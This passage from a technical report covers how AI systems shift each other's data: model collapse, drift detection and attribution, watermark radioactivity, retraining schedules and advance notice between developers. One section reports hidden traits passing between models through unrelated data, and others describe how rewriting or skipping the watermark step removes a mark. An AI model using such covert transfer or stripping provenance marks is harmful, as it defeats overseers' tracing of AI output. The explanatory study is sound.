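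A judge that shares the model's preferences adds much less. If it prefers fluent, familiar text, it will remove the unusual cases that the model already produces too rarely.

Detectors of machine-written text are another outside check, and *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes using them to prevent collapse. But as a detector aged, it would miss more machine-written text.

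Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues use a training method that doesn't require labeling whole documents. It skips any token the model already gives a probability above a threshold, such as 90%, because a model is unusually confident about text it wrote itself. By their measure, models trained this way could tolerate over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapse began.

The method may work less well on text from other companies' models. A Llama model that had received extra training was much more confident about its own output than about unfamiliar text, but the original version of the model was not. The experiments used each model's own output, so they don't show how well the method protects a model from text from unrelated systems.

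### Borrowed names and hidden traits

A model can pick up another model's habits without getting worse at its tasks. If its training data contain many answers in which a chatbot names the company that made it, the model may give that company's name when a user asks who made it. It may also copy the chatbot's favourite phrases or its way of refusing requests. A developer can correct a wrong name with a little extra training, but a copied style is harder to notice and to distinguish from ordinary good writing.

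Some traits can spread from one model to another through text unrelated to those traits. Xie and Hu describe experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. When they trained a copy of the original model on this data, it came to prefer owls too. Filtering the data for proper format didn't prevent this. The effect also appeared with code and written-out reasoning, but they did not observe it when the two models were built from different base models.

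This condition limits the danger from ordinary web text, since competing companies often train their own base models. But many smaller developers start from the same downloadable model and could pass traits to one another if they train on each other's output. The experiments used data from a single teacher, while on the web that teacher's text would be mixed with text from many other sources. Xie and Hu suggest testing whether such traits survive several rounds of training.

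### Whether deployed models have become worse

These experiments show that the mechanism works in small models, usually trained on far more machine-written data and far less human text than a commercial developer would use. None of them shows that a deployed language model has become worse because of other systems' text on the web.

Training on other models' text may have harmed newer models even though they are much more capable than older ones. Developers have also increased computing power, improved their training methods and added synthetic data of their own, so a model could be better than its predecessor but worse than it would have been if all its web text had been written by humans. The damage is most likely to affect rare facts, languages with few speakers and unusual styles, which have little effect on average test scores. Shumailov and colleagues add that rare cases often matter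 most to marginalised groups.

A direct test would compare two models trained in the same way, one on a recent web crawl and the other on the same crawl with the machine-written pages replaced by human ones on similar subjects. The evaluation would have to cover rare knowledge and variety in the models' output as well as the usual benchmarks. Detection errors would leave some machine-written pages in the second dataset, which would blur the comparison. Outside researchers could run a small version on public data such as FineWeb.

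## Detecting the shift and finding out which system caused it

Developers could learn how other companies' models affected a language model by training a second one without machine-written text and comparing the two. Developers of systems already in use can rarely run such an experiment, so they have to rely on the data and errors they observe. Drift detection uses statistical monitoring to signal when incoming data or errors no longer match a reference period. Attribution, which is much harder, means finding out which deployment, one's own or another's, caused the change.

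Suppose a company's driverless cars predict what nearby vehicles will do next, and 4% of the predictions are wrong. A rival then launches a robotaxi service in one of the cities where the company operates.

### Three ways to detect a shift

The company can compare recent inputs with those from before the launch. A two-sample test measures how much two samples differ and how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single measurement, such as time headway. It compares the shares of old and new readings below each possible value and finds the largest gap. If nothing has changed and each sample has 10,000 independent readings, the gap exceeds 1.9 percentage points only 5% of the time. If 30% of the old headways were under two seconds but only 26% of the new ones are, the traffic has almost certainly changed.

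A classifier can compare many measurements at once. The company labels each scene "old" or "new", trains a classifier on some of the scenes, and tests it on 2,000 others, half of them old. If nothing has changed, the classifier will be right about 50% of the time, and it would reach 53% by luck less than once in 200 tests. The scenes it most confidently labels as new also hint at what has changed.

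Both methods can miss concept shift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) found in its experiments that one type of drift lowered accuracy without altering the inputs. In very large samples, the tests also detect differences too small to matter. With a million test scenes, even 50.2% accuracy is very unlikely to arise by chance.

Monitoring the error rate avoids both problems. A common method, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly splits it into an older part with $n_0$ results and a newer part with $n_1$. It signals drift if the two error rates differ by more than

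$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{n_0}+\frac{1}{n_1}\Big)\ln\frac{4(n_0+n_1)}{\delta}}$$

where $\delta$ sets the tolerated risk of a false alarm. It then discards the older part, so the window shrinks after a change and grows while conditions are stable. With $\delta = 0.01$, confirming a rise from 4.0% to 5.5% takes about 80,000 results in each part. Practical versions also use the variance of the errors, which is small when errors are rare, and need only about 7,500.

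An error monitor misses changes that cancel out. If the rival's cars are easier to predict than people, but people become harder to predict near those cars, the overall error rate may stay at 4%. Error monitoring also requires the true outcomes. A self-driving car's sensors can record within seconds what another vehicle did, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

Until then, the lender can watch its model's confidence. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the expected error rate is one minus its average confidence in the answers it gives. A fall in average confidence from 96% to 94.5% would suggest that the error rate has risen from 4% to 5.5%.

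This works only while the probabilities remain accurate. Suppose a rival lender's new model can pick out the safest borrowers among applicants whom the first lender's model can't tell apart, and the rival wins those borrowers with better offers. The first lender still receives similar-looking applications, and its model is as confident in its predictions as before, but more of its borrowers will default. None of the three methods would detect this before the defaults begin. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), existing methods for estimating performance and tracing causes typically model either an assumed source of shift or changes in how the observed data arise, so a developer has to know something about the shift before trusting the estimate.

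### How false alarms add up

If the company tests 50 measurements every day and accepts a 1% risk of a false alarm on each, it should expect a false alarm every two days, or about 180 a year. After investigating many false alarms, staff may ignore a real one. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, warns that poorly explained alerts contribute to alert fatigue.

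Dividing the accepted risk by the number of tests reduces false alarms. At 0.02% per measurement, a false alarm occurs about once every 100 days, but small real shifts take longer to detect. The company could instead wait for an alarm to repeat the next day, but a holiday weekend would trigger it on both days. That alarm would reflect a real change in traffic that the rival didn't cause.

### Why an alarm doesn't identify the cause

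A drift test compares two sets of numbers, and many causes can produce the same difference between them. New robotaxis, a school holiday and a faulty sensor could each change the recorded headways. The literature review makes the same point about seasonal changes and parsing errors, in which software misreads incoming data.

The company should first rule out its own faults. If errors also rise when it runs old recordings through its current software, other cars on today's roads can't be the reason. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* treats attribution as this kind of test, in which a developer reproduces a suspected change on reference data. The paper separates changes in the population from changes in how software prepares the model's inputs.

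When several things have changed, the company needs a way to work out how much each contributed to the problem. The literature review describes Causal System Maps, a method by Leest and colleagues that starts from a diagram of which parts of the environment and the software affect which others. After an alarm, the method uses Shapley values, which average each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. Suppose a sensor fault alone would add 0.5 points to the error rate, the rival's launch alone would add 1.0, and together they add 2.1. The fault contributes 0.5 points if it comes first and 1.1 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.8 points, and the launch's share is the remaining 1.3.

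This method can't attribute the shift to a system missing from the diagram, so the company must already suspect the rival and have some data on where the rival's cars drive.

### Separating out a model's own effect

A randomised hold-out is a randomly chosen group of cases for which the developer computes predictions that nobody acts on. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of a hospital whose model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff give high-risk patients extra care, which prevents some readmissions and makes the predictions look wrong.

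Suppose the model predicts that 20% of a group will return to the hospital, but only 12% do. In a hold-out group, whose scores the staff never saw, 17% return. Acting on the predictions therefore accounts for five points of the eight-point gap. The other three might come from another clinic's AI system, but could equally come from a better drug. Using a hold-out group also means the hospital has to justify withholding extra care from patients it has reason to think need it.

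Holding out individual users doesn't work when everyone shares the same environment. If a navigation app stops giving forecasts to 5% of its users, those users still drive on roads that the other 95% have crowded or emptied. To measure the forecasts' effect, the developer would have to switch them off for whole cities or on randomly selected days.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for drift caused by a model's own predictions. The test temporarily replaces the model with an arbitrary rule and reverses that rule at regular intervals. For example, a lender might approve everyone above a certain income and reject everyone below it for 1,000 applications, then do the opposite for the next 1,000. If approvals attract similar applicants, each income group should grow while the rule favours it, whereas a trend with an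 outside cause would be unlikely to reverse each time the rule does.

The test compares the first 100 cases in each period with the last 100 to check whether a group grew more when the predictions encouraged growth than when they didn't. Gower-Winter and colleagues tried it on artificial streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs for each setting. It usually detected strong effects and often missed weak ones, especially when the periods were short. Sudden outside changes did little harm unless they came more often than the rule changed.

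When predictions had no effect, the test gave false alarms in up to 20% of runs, depending on the setting, although the researchers had set the significance level at 1%. They call these results promising, but a single positive result is weaker evidence than that level implies.

They also tested the detectors ADWIN and DDM. ADWIN detected all but the weakest effects when they came from a model with a simple cut-off. DDM, which responds only to rising errors, detected none because the predictions changed the data without making the model less accurate. Neither detector can distinguish a model's own influence from an outside change.

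The new test worked well on two real datasets with artificial feedback added, but failed on a credit-card dataset in which only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. It requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be unacceptable in a hospital or a moving car. A developer also has to run it before the data settle, because a stable model no longer causes drift to detect.

A negative result doesn't prove that a rival is responsible. If the result is positive, the rival may still have contributed to the shift. If the rival's model reacts to the developer's predictions within a test period, the measured effect of the developer's system will include that reaction.

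### Estimating influence when several models retrain

Retraining makes small changes harder to interpret, because the random error in one model affects the data for the next. For a model with a single parameter, the variance of the estimate after round $t$ is

$$V_t = s^2 + J^2 V_{t-1}$$

where $s^2$ is the variance from the latest sample and $J$ is the fraction of an earlier error that retraining passes on. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* proves a general version for several developers.

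In the example of two navigation apps that observe the same travel times, $J$ is $-0.8$, so the variance eventually reaches about $2.8\,s^2$. If a developer counted only the latest sample's noise, its supposed 95% confidence interval would contain the stable forecast only about 76% of the time, and the developer might mistake random variation for the effect of a rival's launch.

Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, found the same problem in experiments with a single learner, even after repeated retraining. They corrected for it by deploying slightly altered versions of the model and estimating how the data change in response.

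A developer can't vary its rivals' models. To estimate how the data respond to everyone's models, the framework for several developers needs observations under many combinations of those models, each combination drawn at random from a known distribution. Competing companies are unlikely to arrange that. The framework also assumes that developers collect their data independently, but companies often record the same traffic or copy the same web pages. In practice, a developer has to learn from the changes its rivals happen to make.

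### Comparing a city with the launch to one without it

A launch in only some cities comes closest to an experiment. Suppose the driverless-car company finds these error rates:

| | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with the launch | 4.0% | 5.5% | +1.5 points |
| Comparable city without it | 4.1% | 4.4% | +0.3 points |

The second city shows how much errors would probably have risen anyway. Subtracting its change gives

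$$(5.5-4.0)-(4.4-4.1)=1.2$$

so the company attributes 1.2 points to the launch. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It allows the cities to have different error rates from the start, as long as those differences would have stayed the same.

If the 20,000 predictions behind each figure were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 1.8 points. But a storm or a large festival can affect thousands of predictions in one city at once, so the real uncertainty is larger. Comparing more cities would help. If errors rose more in the launch city than in any of 20 similar cities, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 21.

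The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that errors in both cities would have changed by the same amount without the launch. Earlier data can show whether this is plausible. If errors in the launch city had already been rising by 0.1 points a month more than in the other city, and the two measurements are three months apart, 0.3 of the 1.2 points would have appeared anyway. Companies also don't choose launch cities at random. They may prefer fast-growing cities, where traffic is changing for other reasons.

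The launch must also leave the comparison city unaffected. This fails if the company retrains one model on data from both cities, because the rival's cars then influence predictions in both. If 0.2 points of the comparison city's 0.3-point rise came from such spillover, the true effect of the launch is 1.4 points. The company can prevent spillover through the model by keeping a copy of the old model and using it to score both cities. Spillover through people is harder to prevent. For example, commuters who get used to robotaxis in one city may drive differently in the other.

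Finally, the comparison works only if nothing else affects just one of the cities at the same time. Otherwise, the 1.2 points would include the effects of things like roadworks, a new speed limit or a third company's launch. The company can check whether errors rose on the launch date and whether they rose most in the districts where the rival operates. It can also look at individual scenes. If the rival's cars appear in 8% of scenes and account for the whole effect, errors in those scenes must have risen by 15 points. A smaller rise there would suggest that people have changed their driving too, or that there is another cause.

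The company can repeat the comparison when there are later launches in other cities. But if a system launches everywhere on the same day, as new chatbots often do, there is no unaffected city to compare with, and developers need evidence from the data itself.

### Tags, vehicle identities and watermarks

An exchange can require every order to carry a tag that identifies the firm and program that placed it. Investigators can then add up each program's trades during a crash. The tags don't show why a program traded or which earlier order it was reacting to, and other traders usually can't see them.

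A car's cameras can often recognise a robotaxi's make, so the developer can compare the car's error rates around each company's vehicles. This works for direct encounters, but not for changes in how people drive. The cameras also cannot show which software version a robotaxi is running or whether a remote operator has taken over.

Text needs a hidden mark, called a watermark, to be traced to the system that wrote it. In one method, a secret key and the last few tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary, and the language model becomes more likely to choose its next token from that quarter. Ordinary text contains about 250 such tokens per 1,000. A 1,000-token text with 350 is more than seven standard deviations above that, so anyone with the key can be almost certain that it carries the mark. Other methods use the key only to replace the random numbers that a model uses to choose between plausible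 tokens, so on average each token is as likely as before.

Watermarks have become more common because of European law. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026). About 190 organisations have signed the EU's code of practice on marking such content. Anthropic announced that future Claude models would include a watermark based on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, and that it was working to add one to older models.

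A developer with access to each company's watermark detector could estimate how much of its new data came from each company's models. A general AI-text detector is less useful for attribution because it usually doesn't identify the model. Anthropic explains that its key can only show that Claude was probably involved. A negative result doesn't mean that a person wrote the text, because another company's model would have a different key. The watermark is weak in short passages, factual statements, code and human writing that a model has only lightly corrected, and a complete rewrite removes it.

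The watermark also doesn't identify the customer. If a job platform's letter-writing tool ran on Claude, an employer's screening system could trace the letters to Claude but not to the platform, whose launch of the tool caused the shift. And anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can usually leave out the step that adds the watermark.

### Traces of watermarked text in a trained model

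A watermark can survive in a model trained on watermarked text. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had one Llama model write 100,000 instructions with answers, about 14 million tokens, and trained another Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unwatermarked examples. They use "radioactive", a term Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced for images in 2020, to describe text that leaves a detectable trace in a model trained on it.

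The researchers fed marked text into the second model and recorded which token it predicted at each step, because the trace is too faint to find by running the usual detector on a few answers. A model that had learned the watermark would favour the tokens selected by the key. They counted each combination of tokens only once and ignored those the model could have copied from the preceding text. Without these precautions, the test gave strong false alarms even for models that had never seen marked text.

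The share of marked training text needed for detection depended on what the investigator had access to:

| Investigator's access | Marked share | Probability of such a result by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predictions and the marked training texts | 1% | Below $10^{-30}$ |
| Only the model's answers, and the marked training texts | 1% | Below $10^{-10}$ |
| The model's predictions, but not the training texts | 5% | Below $10^{-5}$ |
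| Only the model's answers, and not the training texts | 10% | Below $10^{-5}$ |

The last case is the most realistic for a competitor's chatbot, and in that case the test takes around 10,000 questions. Further training on human text weakened the trace but didn't remove it. The trace was also much weaker when the investigators tested the model in a different language from the watermarked text, or when the watermark depended on more of the preceding tokens. The evidence was overwhelming when the watermark depended on one preceding token, but with four, a typical result would occur by chance about once in 25 tests.

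Later experiments extend the finding to newer watermarks. For *TextSeal* (2026), Sander, Chang and colleagues trained a small model on about 2,000 watermarked solutions to mathematics problems, which a larger model had written. All three watermarks they tried left clear traces in the small model, including SynthID, on which Claude's watermark is based. But the test used the exact training texts and the small model's internal predictions. *Watermark Basins* (2026) calls such a test idealised, because an investigator who can only send questions to a model can't run it.

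*Leave No TRACE* (2025) reports a test that needs only a model's answers. The trace remained after further training on 2.94 million unmarked examples, although the probability of getting the result by chance rose from about $10^{-94}$ to $10^{-36}$. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a model picked up a mark from the scores another model gave its answers, without receiving any of that model's text. A developer who searched only for copied text would miss this kind of influence.

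It is less clear whether these tests would work on a model trained on the open web. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) notes that detection depends on the proportion of marked text among all training tokens. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues gave existing models a little extra training on small datasets, whereas a web crawl mixes text from many companies, each with its own key, into trillions of other tokens. The company that holds a key would also have to run the test or share the key, so the affected developer can't investigate alone.

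A clear trace proves that a model trained on marked text, directly or through web pages that contained it, but doesn't show whether the text harmed the model.

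## When and how to retrain

Retraining often reduces the errors a shift has caused, even if the developer never identifies the system responsible. But a new version costs money, needs testing, and can cause another shift once deployed. The developer therefore has to consider how quickly its current model loses accuracy and how other systems will respond to the new one.

### The simplest rule

Suppose that each retraining costs $c$ dollars. On the day of release the model's errors cost nothing extra, but every day after that they cost $a$ dollars a day more than the day before. A developer who retrains every $T$ days pays an average of

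$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{aT}{2}$$

dollars a day. The total is lowest where the two terms are equal, which gives

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{a}}$$

If $c$ is 20,000 dollars and $a$ is 100 dollars, the best interval is 20 days and the average cost is 2,000 dollars a day. Retraining every 10 or 40 days would cost 2,500 dollars a day, so a rough estimate of $a$ is good enough.

A developer can estimate $a$ by training a model on data up to some past date and measuring its errors in each of the following weeks. The estimate may be close to zero. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) compared forecasting models on two collections of sales data, and for all but one model, retraining frequency hardly affected accuracy.

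The formula assumes that the model ages in the same way no matter when the developer retrains. Suppose instead that rivals adjust to each new version within a day, that their adjustment costs the developer 1,000 dollars a day until its next release, when they adjust again, and that nothing else changes. Ten days after a release, the developer finds that errors cost 1,000 dollars a day more than at the start, concludes that $a$ is 100, and retrains every 20 days. Each retraining costs 20,000 dollars but saves only 1,000, because rivals adjust again within a day. If the developer had checked after five days, it would have estimated $a$ at 200 and retrained every 14 days, wasting even more money. The warning sign is a jump in errors right after each release, instead of the steady climb that ordinary ageing would produce.

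### Deciding from the data

Drift alarms can replace a fixed retraining schedule, but they don't measure the cost of retraining or whether the change affects the cases the model has to handle. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) gives the example of a property firm whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, retraining will do little for these customers.

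Their method, CARA, needs recent data with known outcomes, the recent queries (the cases the model had to answer), the current model and the cost of retraining. The developer states this cost as the number of wrong answers it would accept to avoid one retraining. For each query $q$, CARA then estimates how much the model's age matters:

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\text{sim}(q,x)\,\ell(M,x,y)$$

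Here $D$ is the recent data, and $\ell$ is 1 if the model $M$ gets example $x$ wrong and 0 otherwise. The similarity $\text{sim}(q,x)$ is close to 1 for examples that resemble the query and close to 0 for the rest, so a mistake counts for little unless it is near something customers ask about. CARA adds up these estimates and subtracts the same sum for the model's training data. The subtraction matters when customers start asking harder questions about an unchanged world, because the model then makes more mistakes, but a new model would make them too.

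The remaining sum is the model's staleness. CARA has three decision rules: retrain when staleness passes a threshold, when total staleness since the last retraining passes a threshold, or at a fixed interval. The developer picks the threshold or interval that would have had the lowest cost on past data. The table compares the first rule with the drift detectors ADWIN and DDM. Excess cost is the percentage above the cost of the best possible schedule, which can only be found by knowing the future.

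| Dataset | Excess cost: CARA | ADWIN | DDM | Accuracy: CARA | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 8% | 286% | 157% | 68% | 72% | 73% |
| Flight delays | 6% | 86% | 100% | 60% | 62% | 60% |
| Forest types | 26% | 74% | 57% | 66% | 80% | 76% |

In Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's own averages, none of CARA's three rules was more accurate than either detector on any of these datasets, and on flight delays all three retrained at least as often as the detectors. This contradicts their claim that CARA was more accurate while retraining less. The cost figures also count estimated staleness, which CARA minimises, so they are biased in its favour. CARA still yields real savings where retraining is expensive. On electricity prices, the threshold rule retrained 2.4 times on average, against 20 times for ADWIN.

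Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, forecast the accuracy of models that haven't been trained yet. They fit a simple regression to the records of earlier models, using when each was trained, when it made its predictions, and how much the data had changed in between. The forecasts give a range of likely total costs for retraining now and another for keeping the current model. The developer retrains if the 95th percentile, a near-worst outcome, is lower for retraining.

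The method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA did slightly better on the seventh, flight delays. On three of the six, the method's advantage over CARA was well under 1%. Its largest advantage was for a classifier of wildlife photographs, where its cost was 18% below that of the next best method. On electricity prices, when one retraining counted as much as getting 10% of one period's predictions wrong, the method retrained 2.5 times and reached 75% accuracy. The best possible schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%.

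Both studies replayed recorded or artificial data, so their methods share the simple formula's hidden assumption that the retraining schedule does not affect what happens next. The methods also learn from how models aged in the past, and a rival's first launch may be unlike anything in the record. Worse, if several developers use similar rules, one storm or one launch can push them all over their thresholds and lead them to retrain in the same week.

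### Moving part of the way

Retraining together is what drove the three navigation apps apart. Their collective influence $L$ was 1.2, and each new forecast overshot the stable one by more than the last. Suppose each developer now moves its forecast $\theta$ only a fraction $s$ of the way towards the observed travel time $z$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + s\,(z-\theta)$$

While the apps have the same forecast, the travel time is $60 - L\theta$, so each round multiplies the distance from the stable forecast by $1 - s(1+L)$. The forecasts settle if this number lies between −1 and 1, which requires

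$$s < \frac{2}{1+L}$$

For $L = 1.2$ the limit is 0.91. From a start of 30 minutes, different fractions give:

| Fraction moved | Distance multiplied each round by | Rounds until within 0.1 minutes of 27.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | Never |
| 0.9 | −0.98 | 164 |
| 0.5 | −0.1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 14 |

A developer can take a half step by adding a penalty on the distance between the new model and the current one. With squared error, weighting the penalty and the fit equally gives $s = 0.5$. Releasing the new version to half the users has the same immediate effect on traffic, because the average driver sees a forecast halfway between the old and the new.

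In this example, one careful developer is enough. If one app moves halfway and the other two jump all the way, the forecasts still settle, though the distance shrinks by only about 7% a round. This works because two apps would settle without the third. In a larger group, one careful member might make no difference. No developer can calculate the safe step from its own model alone, as with the hedge funds in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*.

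### Taking turns

The developers can also make full moves if they take turns. If the first app retrains alone, its forecast drops from 30 to 24 minutes, and the trip then takes 26.4. The second app retrains on that trip time, the third on the trip time that follows, and so on. The successive forecasts are 24, 26.4, 27.8, 28.7, 26.8 and 26.7, and after three turns each, all three apps are within half a minute of 27.3. Taking turns works for any number of apps with equal influence, as long as each one's own influence is below 1.

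Rival companies don't need a formal rota to take turns retraining, because those on unrelated schedules will often do so by accident. This won't happen if they all retrain on the first of the month. Each developer also has to wait until its data reflect the previous app's change. If the first app changed yesterday and the second retrains on a month of records, the two have in effect retrained at the same time.

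Retraining more often would not keep the three apps' forecasts from becoming absurd. If the apps made full, simultaneous updates every day instead of every week, they would reach the same forecasts in a seventh of the time.

### Working out how strong the feedback is

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two successive retrainings can reveal the strength of the feedback. The three apps' forecasts went from 30 to 24 to 31.2, so the changes were −6 and +7.2, and their ratio is −1.2. Anyone who knows this ratio can calculate the stable forecast directly:

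$$\frac{24 + 1.2 \times 30}{1 + 1.2} = 27.3$$

All three developers see the same travel times, so each could do this calculation without talking to the others. If all three used the result, the swings would stop immediately.

The calculation works only if nothing else changed between the two retrainings. If a fourth app launched in the second week, for example, the ratio would change. Hardt acknowledges this limitation for any environment that changes over time. The ratio also measures the response to all three apps changing together, so a developer can't use it to isolate the effect of its own model.

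The sign of the ratio matters as much as its size. When it is negative, a higher prediction lowers the outcome and retraining overshoots, but smaller steps can fix this. When it is positive, a higher prediction raises the outcome. Hardt's example is a video platform that gives a video more prominence when it predicts longer viewing, which then increases viewing time. If each extra predicted minute adds 1.2 minutes of actual viewing, the predictions keep rising, and smaller steps only slow the rise.

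For this case Hardt proposes a penalty on large predictions, which divides every retrained prediction by $1+\delta$. Retraining then settles if the size of the feedback is below $1+\delta$, so $\delta = 0.5$ would be enough here. The predictions come out too low, but if the feedback is equally strong for every video, they still rank the videos by the part of their appeal that doesn't depend on the platform. A recommender needs little more than this ranking, but a navigation app needs the actual travel time. With the same penalty, the three apps' forecasts would settle at 22.2 minutes for a trip that takes 33.3, and their developers would have to correct them afterwards.

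### When to retrain promptly

If a rival launches one product and then leaves it unchanged, there is little reason to delay retraining. Suppose the launch permanently raises a developer's losses by 2,000 dollars a day, and retraining for 20,000 dollars would eliminate the increase. Retraining would recover its cost in ten days. A developer who had retrained the day before the launch and kept to a 20-day schedule would lose 38,000 dollars over the 19 days until the next retraining. The main reason to wait a few days is to collect enough data from after the launch.

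Lee and Zrnic put a limit on how much a developer can lose by always retraining on the latest data. Under the usual conditions on the loss, the total extra loss, compared with using the stable model of each round, is at most

$$\frac{K}{1-(1-\alpha)\rho}\,\big(\text{starting distance} + \text{total movement of the stable model}\big)$$

Here $K$ is how fast the loss can change with the model, $\alpha$ is the smallest share of the data that changes for outside reasons in any round, and $\rho$ is the strength of the developer's own feedback. The limit holds if $(1-\alpha)\rho$ is below 1. A single launch moves the stable model once and adds a fixed amount to the limit. A rival that changes its product unpredictably every week adds to the limit every week, because a model trained on last week's data misses this week's change.

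A larger outside share also weakens the developer's own feedback. With $\rho = 1.2$, the condition fails if all the data respond to the developer's model but holds if only four-fifths do. The theorem supports prompt retraining after a launch like the one above. It doesn't cover rivals that react to the developer's releases, so it doesn't support prompt retraining in a contest like the one among the three apps.

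### Releasing every update or waiting

Some systems can adjust their parameters after every data point, but the developer must still choose whether to release each update or collect many and release them together. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call these strategies greedy and lazy deployment in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. They prove that both reach the stable model if $\rho$ is below 1, and that lazy deployment can do so with far fewer releases but needs more data.

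How strongly a model affects its own data determines whether it settles faster when the developer releases every update immediately or waits between releases. In one experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a model estimates an average that its own estimate $\theta$ pushes upwards, to $10 + \varepsilon\theta$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, a release hardly changes the data, so the developer might as well use each improvement immediately. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.9, the average moves almost as far as the estimate does, so each small update closes only a tenth as much of the gap between them as it would if the average stayed fixed. A developer who waits can fit the current data properly before changing them again. The same pattern appeared in a simulation of loan applicants who alter their details to suit the bank's model. Immediate release did better when applicants could change little,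 and waiting did much better when they could change a lot.

This advice would be wrong for the three navigation apps, because their feedback is strong but pushes the other way. If each developer waited until its model fit the latest data perfectly, it would make the full jump that caused the apps to diverge, while a series of small updates would bring them to 27.3. Waiting is also less useful when rivals release often, because the data a developer collects in the meantime come from several versions of the rivals' systems.

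### Which data to use

The newest data reflect current conditions, but they are scarce, and training on them alone makes overshooting more likely. Keeping older data steadies the model. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that training on an equal mixture of the last two datasets extends the range in which retraining is certain to settle. The upper limit of that range rises from 1 to about 1.15 on their measure of influence.

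In one simulation, loan applicants' details changed in response to the lender's model. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in the model's loss after each release, especially in the early rounds. Longer histories helped further, but by less and less, while computing time and memory kept growing.

The gain can be larger than the theorem guarantees. If the three navigation apps train on their last two rounds, their forecasts settle, as they would for any collective influence below 2. The forecasts also settle if the apps train on the entire history. But for influence of any strength or form, Farina and Perdomo guarantee stability only for a random mixture of the deployed models, not for the latest model alone.

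Old data make a retrained model less accurate after a one-time change. Suppose an app has 100 days of records when a new system permanently adds ten minutes to a trip. Twenty days later, a model trained on the whole history predicts only a sixth of the increase, so its estimate is 8.3 minutes too low. The estimate from a model trained on the last 30 days is 3.3 minutes too low.

A developer could therefore discard old data after a confirmed launch and keep it otherwise. Discarding it automatically is risky, because the change may be a swing caused by the developers' own retraining. In that case, a training set that shrinks with ADWIN's window loses the old data that would have damped the swing. It is often better to discard selectively. A driverless-car company can keep its old recordings of streets without robotaxis, since those may still be accurate, and replace only the scenes that a rival's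 robotaxis have changed.

Simulated rivals can fill gaps in the recordings, such as rare meetings between three companies' cars. Before releasing anything, a developer could also let the simulated rivals retrain for several rounds to see whether the whole group's behavior settles. Both uses depend on how well the simulated rivals match the real ones. A model can learn to rely on habits that only simulated cars have, so training against many different versions of the rivals is safer than training against one best guess.

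### Restricting use until the new version is ready

A retrained model can fail where the old one did well. Regol and colleagues note that deploying a new version generally carries more risk, and that extensive validation makes retraining expensive in high-stakes settings. If testing raises the cost of retraining in the first example from 20,000 to 320,000 dollars, the formula's best interval grows from 20 days to 80, and the model's errors cost 8,000 dollars on the last day of that interval.

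A safety-critical developer should first decide what error rate it will tolerate. It should not weigh errors against testing costs, as a shop reasonably might, because a car's errors can injure people. If a driving model reaches the tolerated error rate 30 days after its training data end, and testing a new version takes 21 days, each version is fit for unrestricted use for only nine days after release. Unless the company can test faster or build a model whose error rate rises more slowly, it will have to restrict what the cars do for the rest of the time.

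The company could keep its cars out of the districts where the rival operates, lower their speed there, or add a safety driver. A lender can send the affected applications to loan officers, and a hospital can stop using a risk score to decide who gets extra care. Going back to the previous version, the usual remedy for a faulty release, doesn't help much here because that version was also trained on data from before the rival's system was deployed.

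The company needs to test the retrained model on recent scenes as well as recordings from before the launch, because the old model may well score higher on the older recordings. Even recent scenes can't show how rivals will respond to the new version. Releasing it in one city first limits the damage if they respond badly and lets the company compare that city with another.

Restrictions also cut off the data needed for retraining. A company that withdraws its cars from a district learns nothing more about the traffic there. It can instead send cars with human drivers and have the new model make predictions without steering. This shows how well the model predicts the rival's cars, but not how those cars would respond to the model's driving.

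## Whether developers owe each other advance notice

A developer that learns of a rival's new system from its own rising error rate has to collect data, retrain and test while the errors continue. Advance notice of the deployment or change would let the developer start sooner. Freelancer.com gave no advance notice when it launched its letter-writing tool in April 2023.

How much a notice helps depends on what it contains. In the navigation example, the launch of a third app left every forecast wrong by 13 minutes. If its developer had announced the launch date and the expected number of drivers, all three developers could have calculated the new stable forecast of 27.3 minutes and switched to it on launch day. The trip would then have taken as long as forecast. If the other two developers had known only the date, and all three had retrained their apps on the first day's data, the errors would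 have grown.

### An argument for a duty

The argument that a developer owes others this information has five premises:

1. A developer can sometimes foresee that its deployment will make other developers' systems fail.
2. It knows about the deployment before they do.
3. With notice, they could prevent harm to third parties, such as pedestrians or job applicants.
4. Giving notice costs less than the harm it would prevent.
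5. Anyone who can foresee contributing to a serious harm, and can help prevent it at a lower cost, ought to do so.

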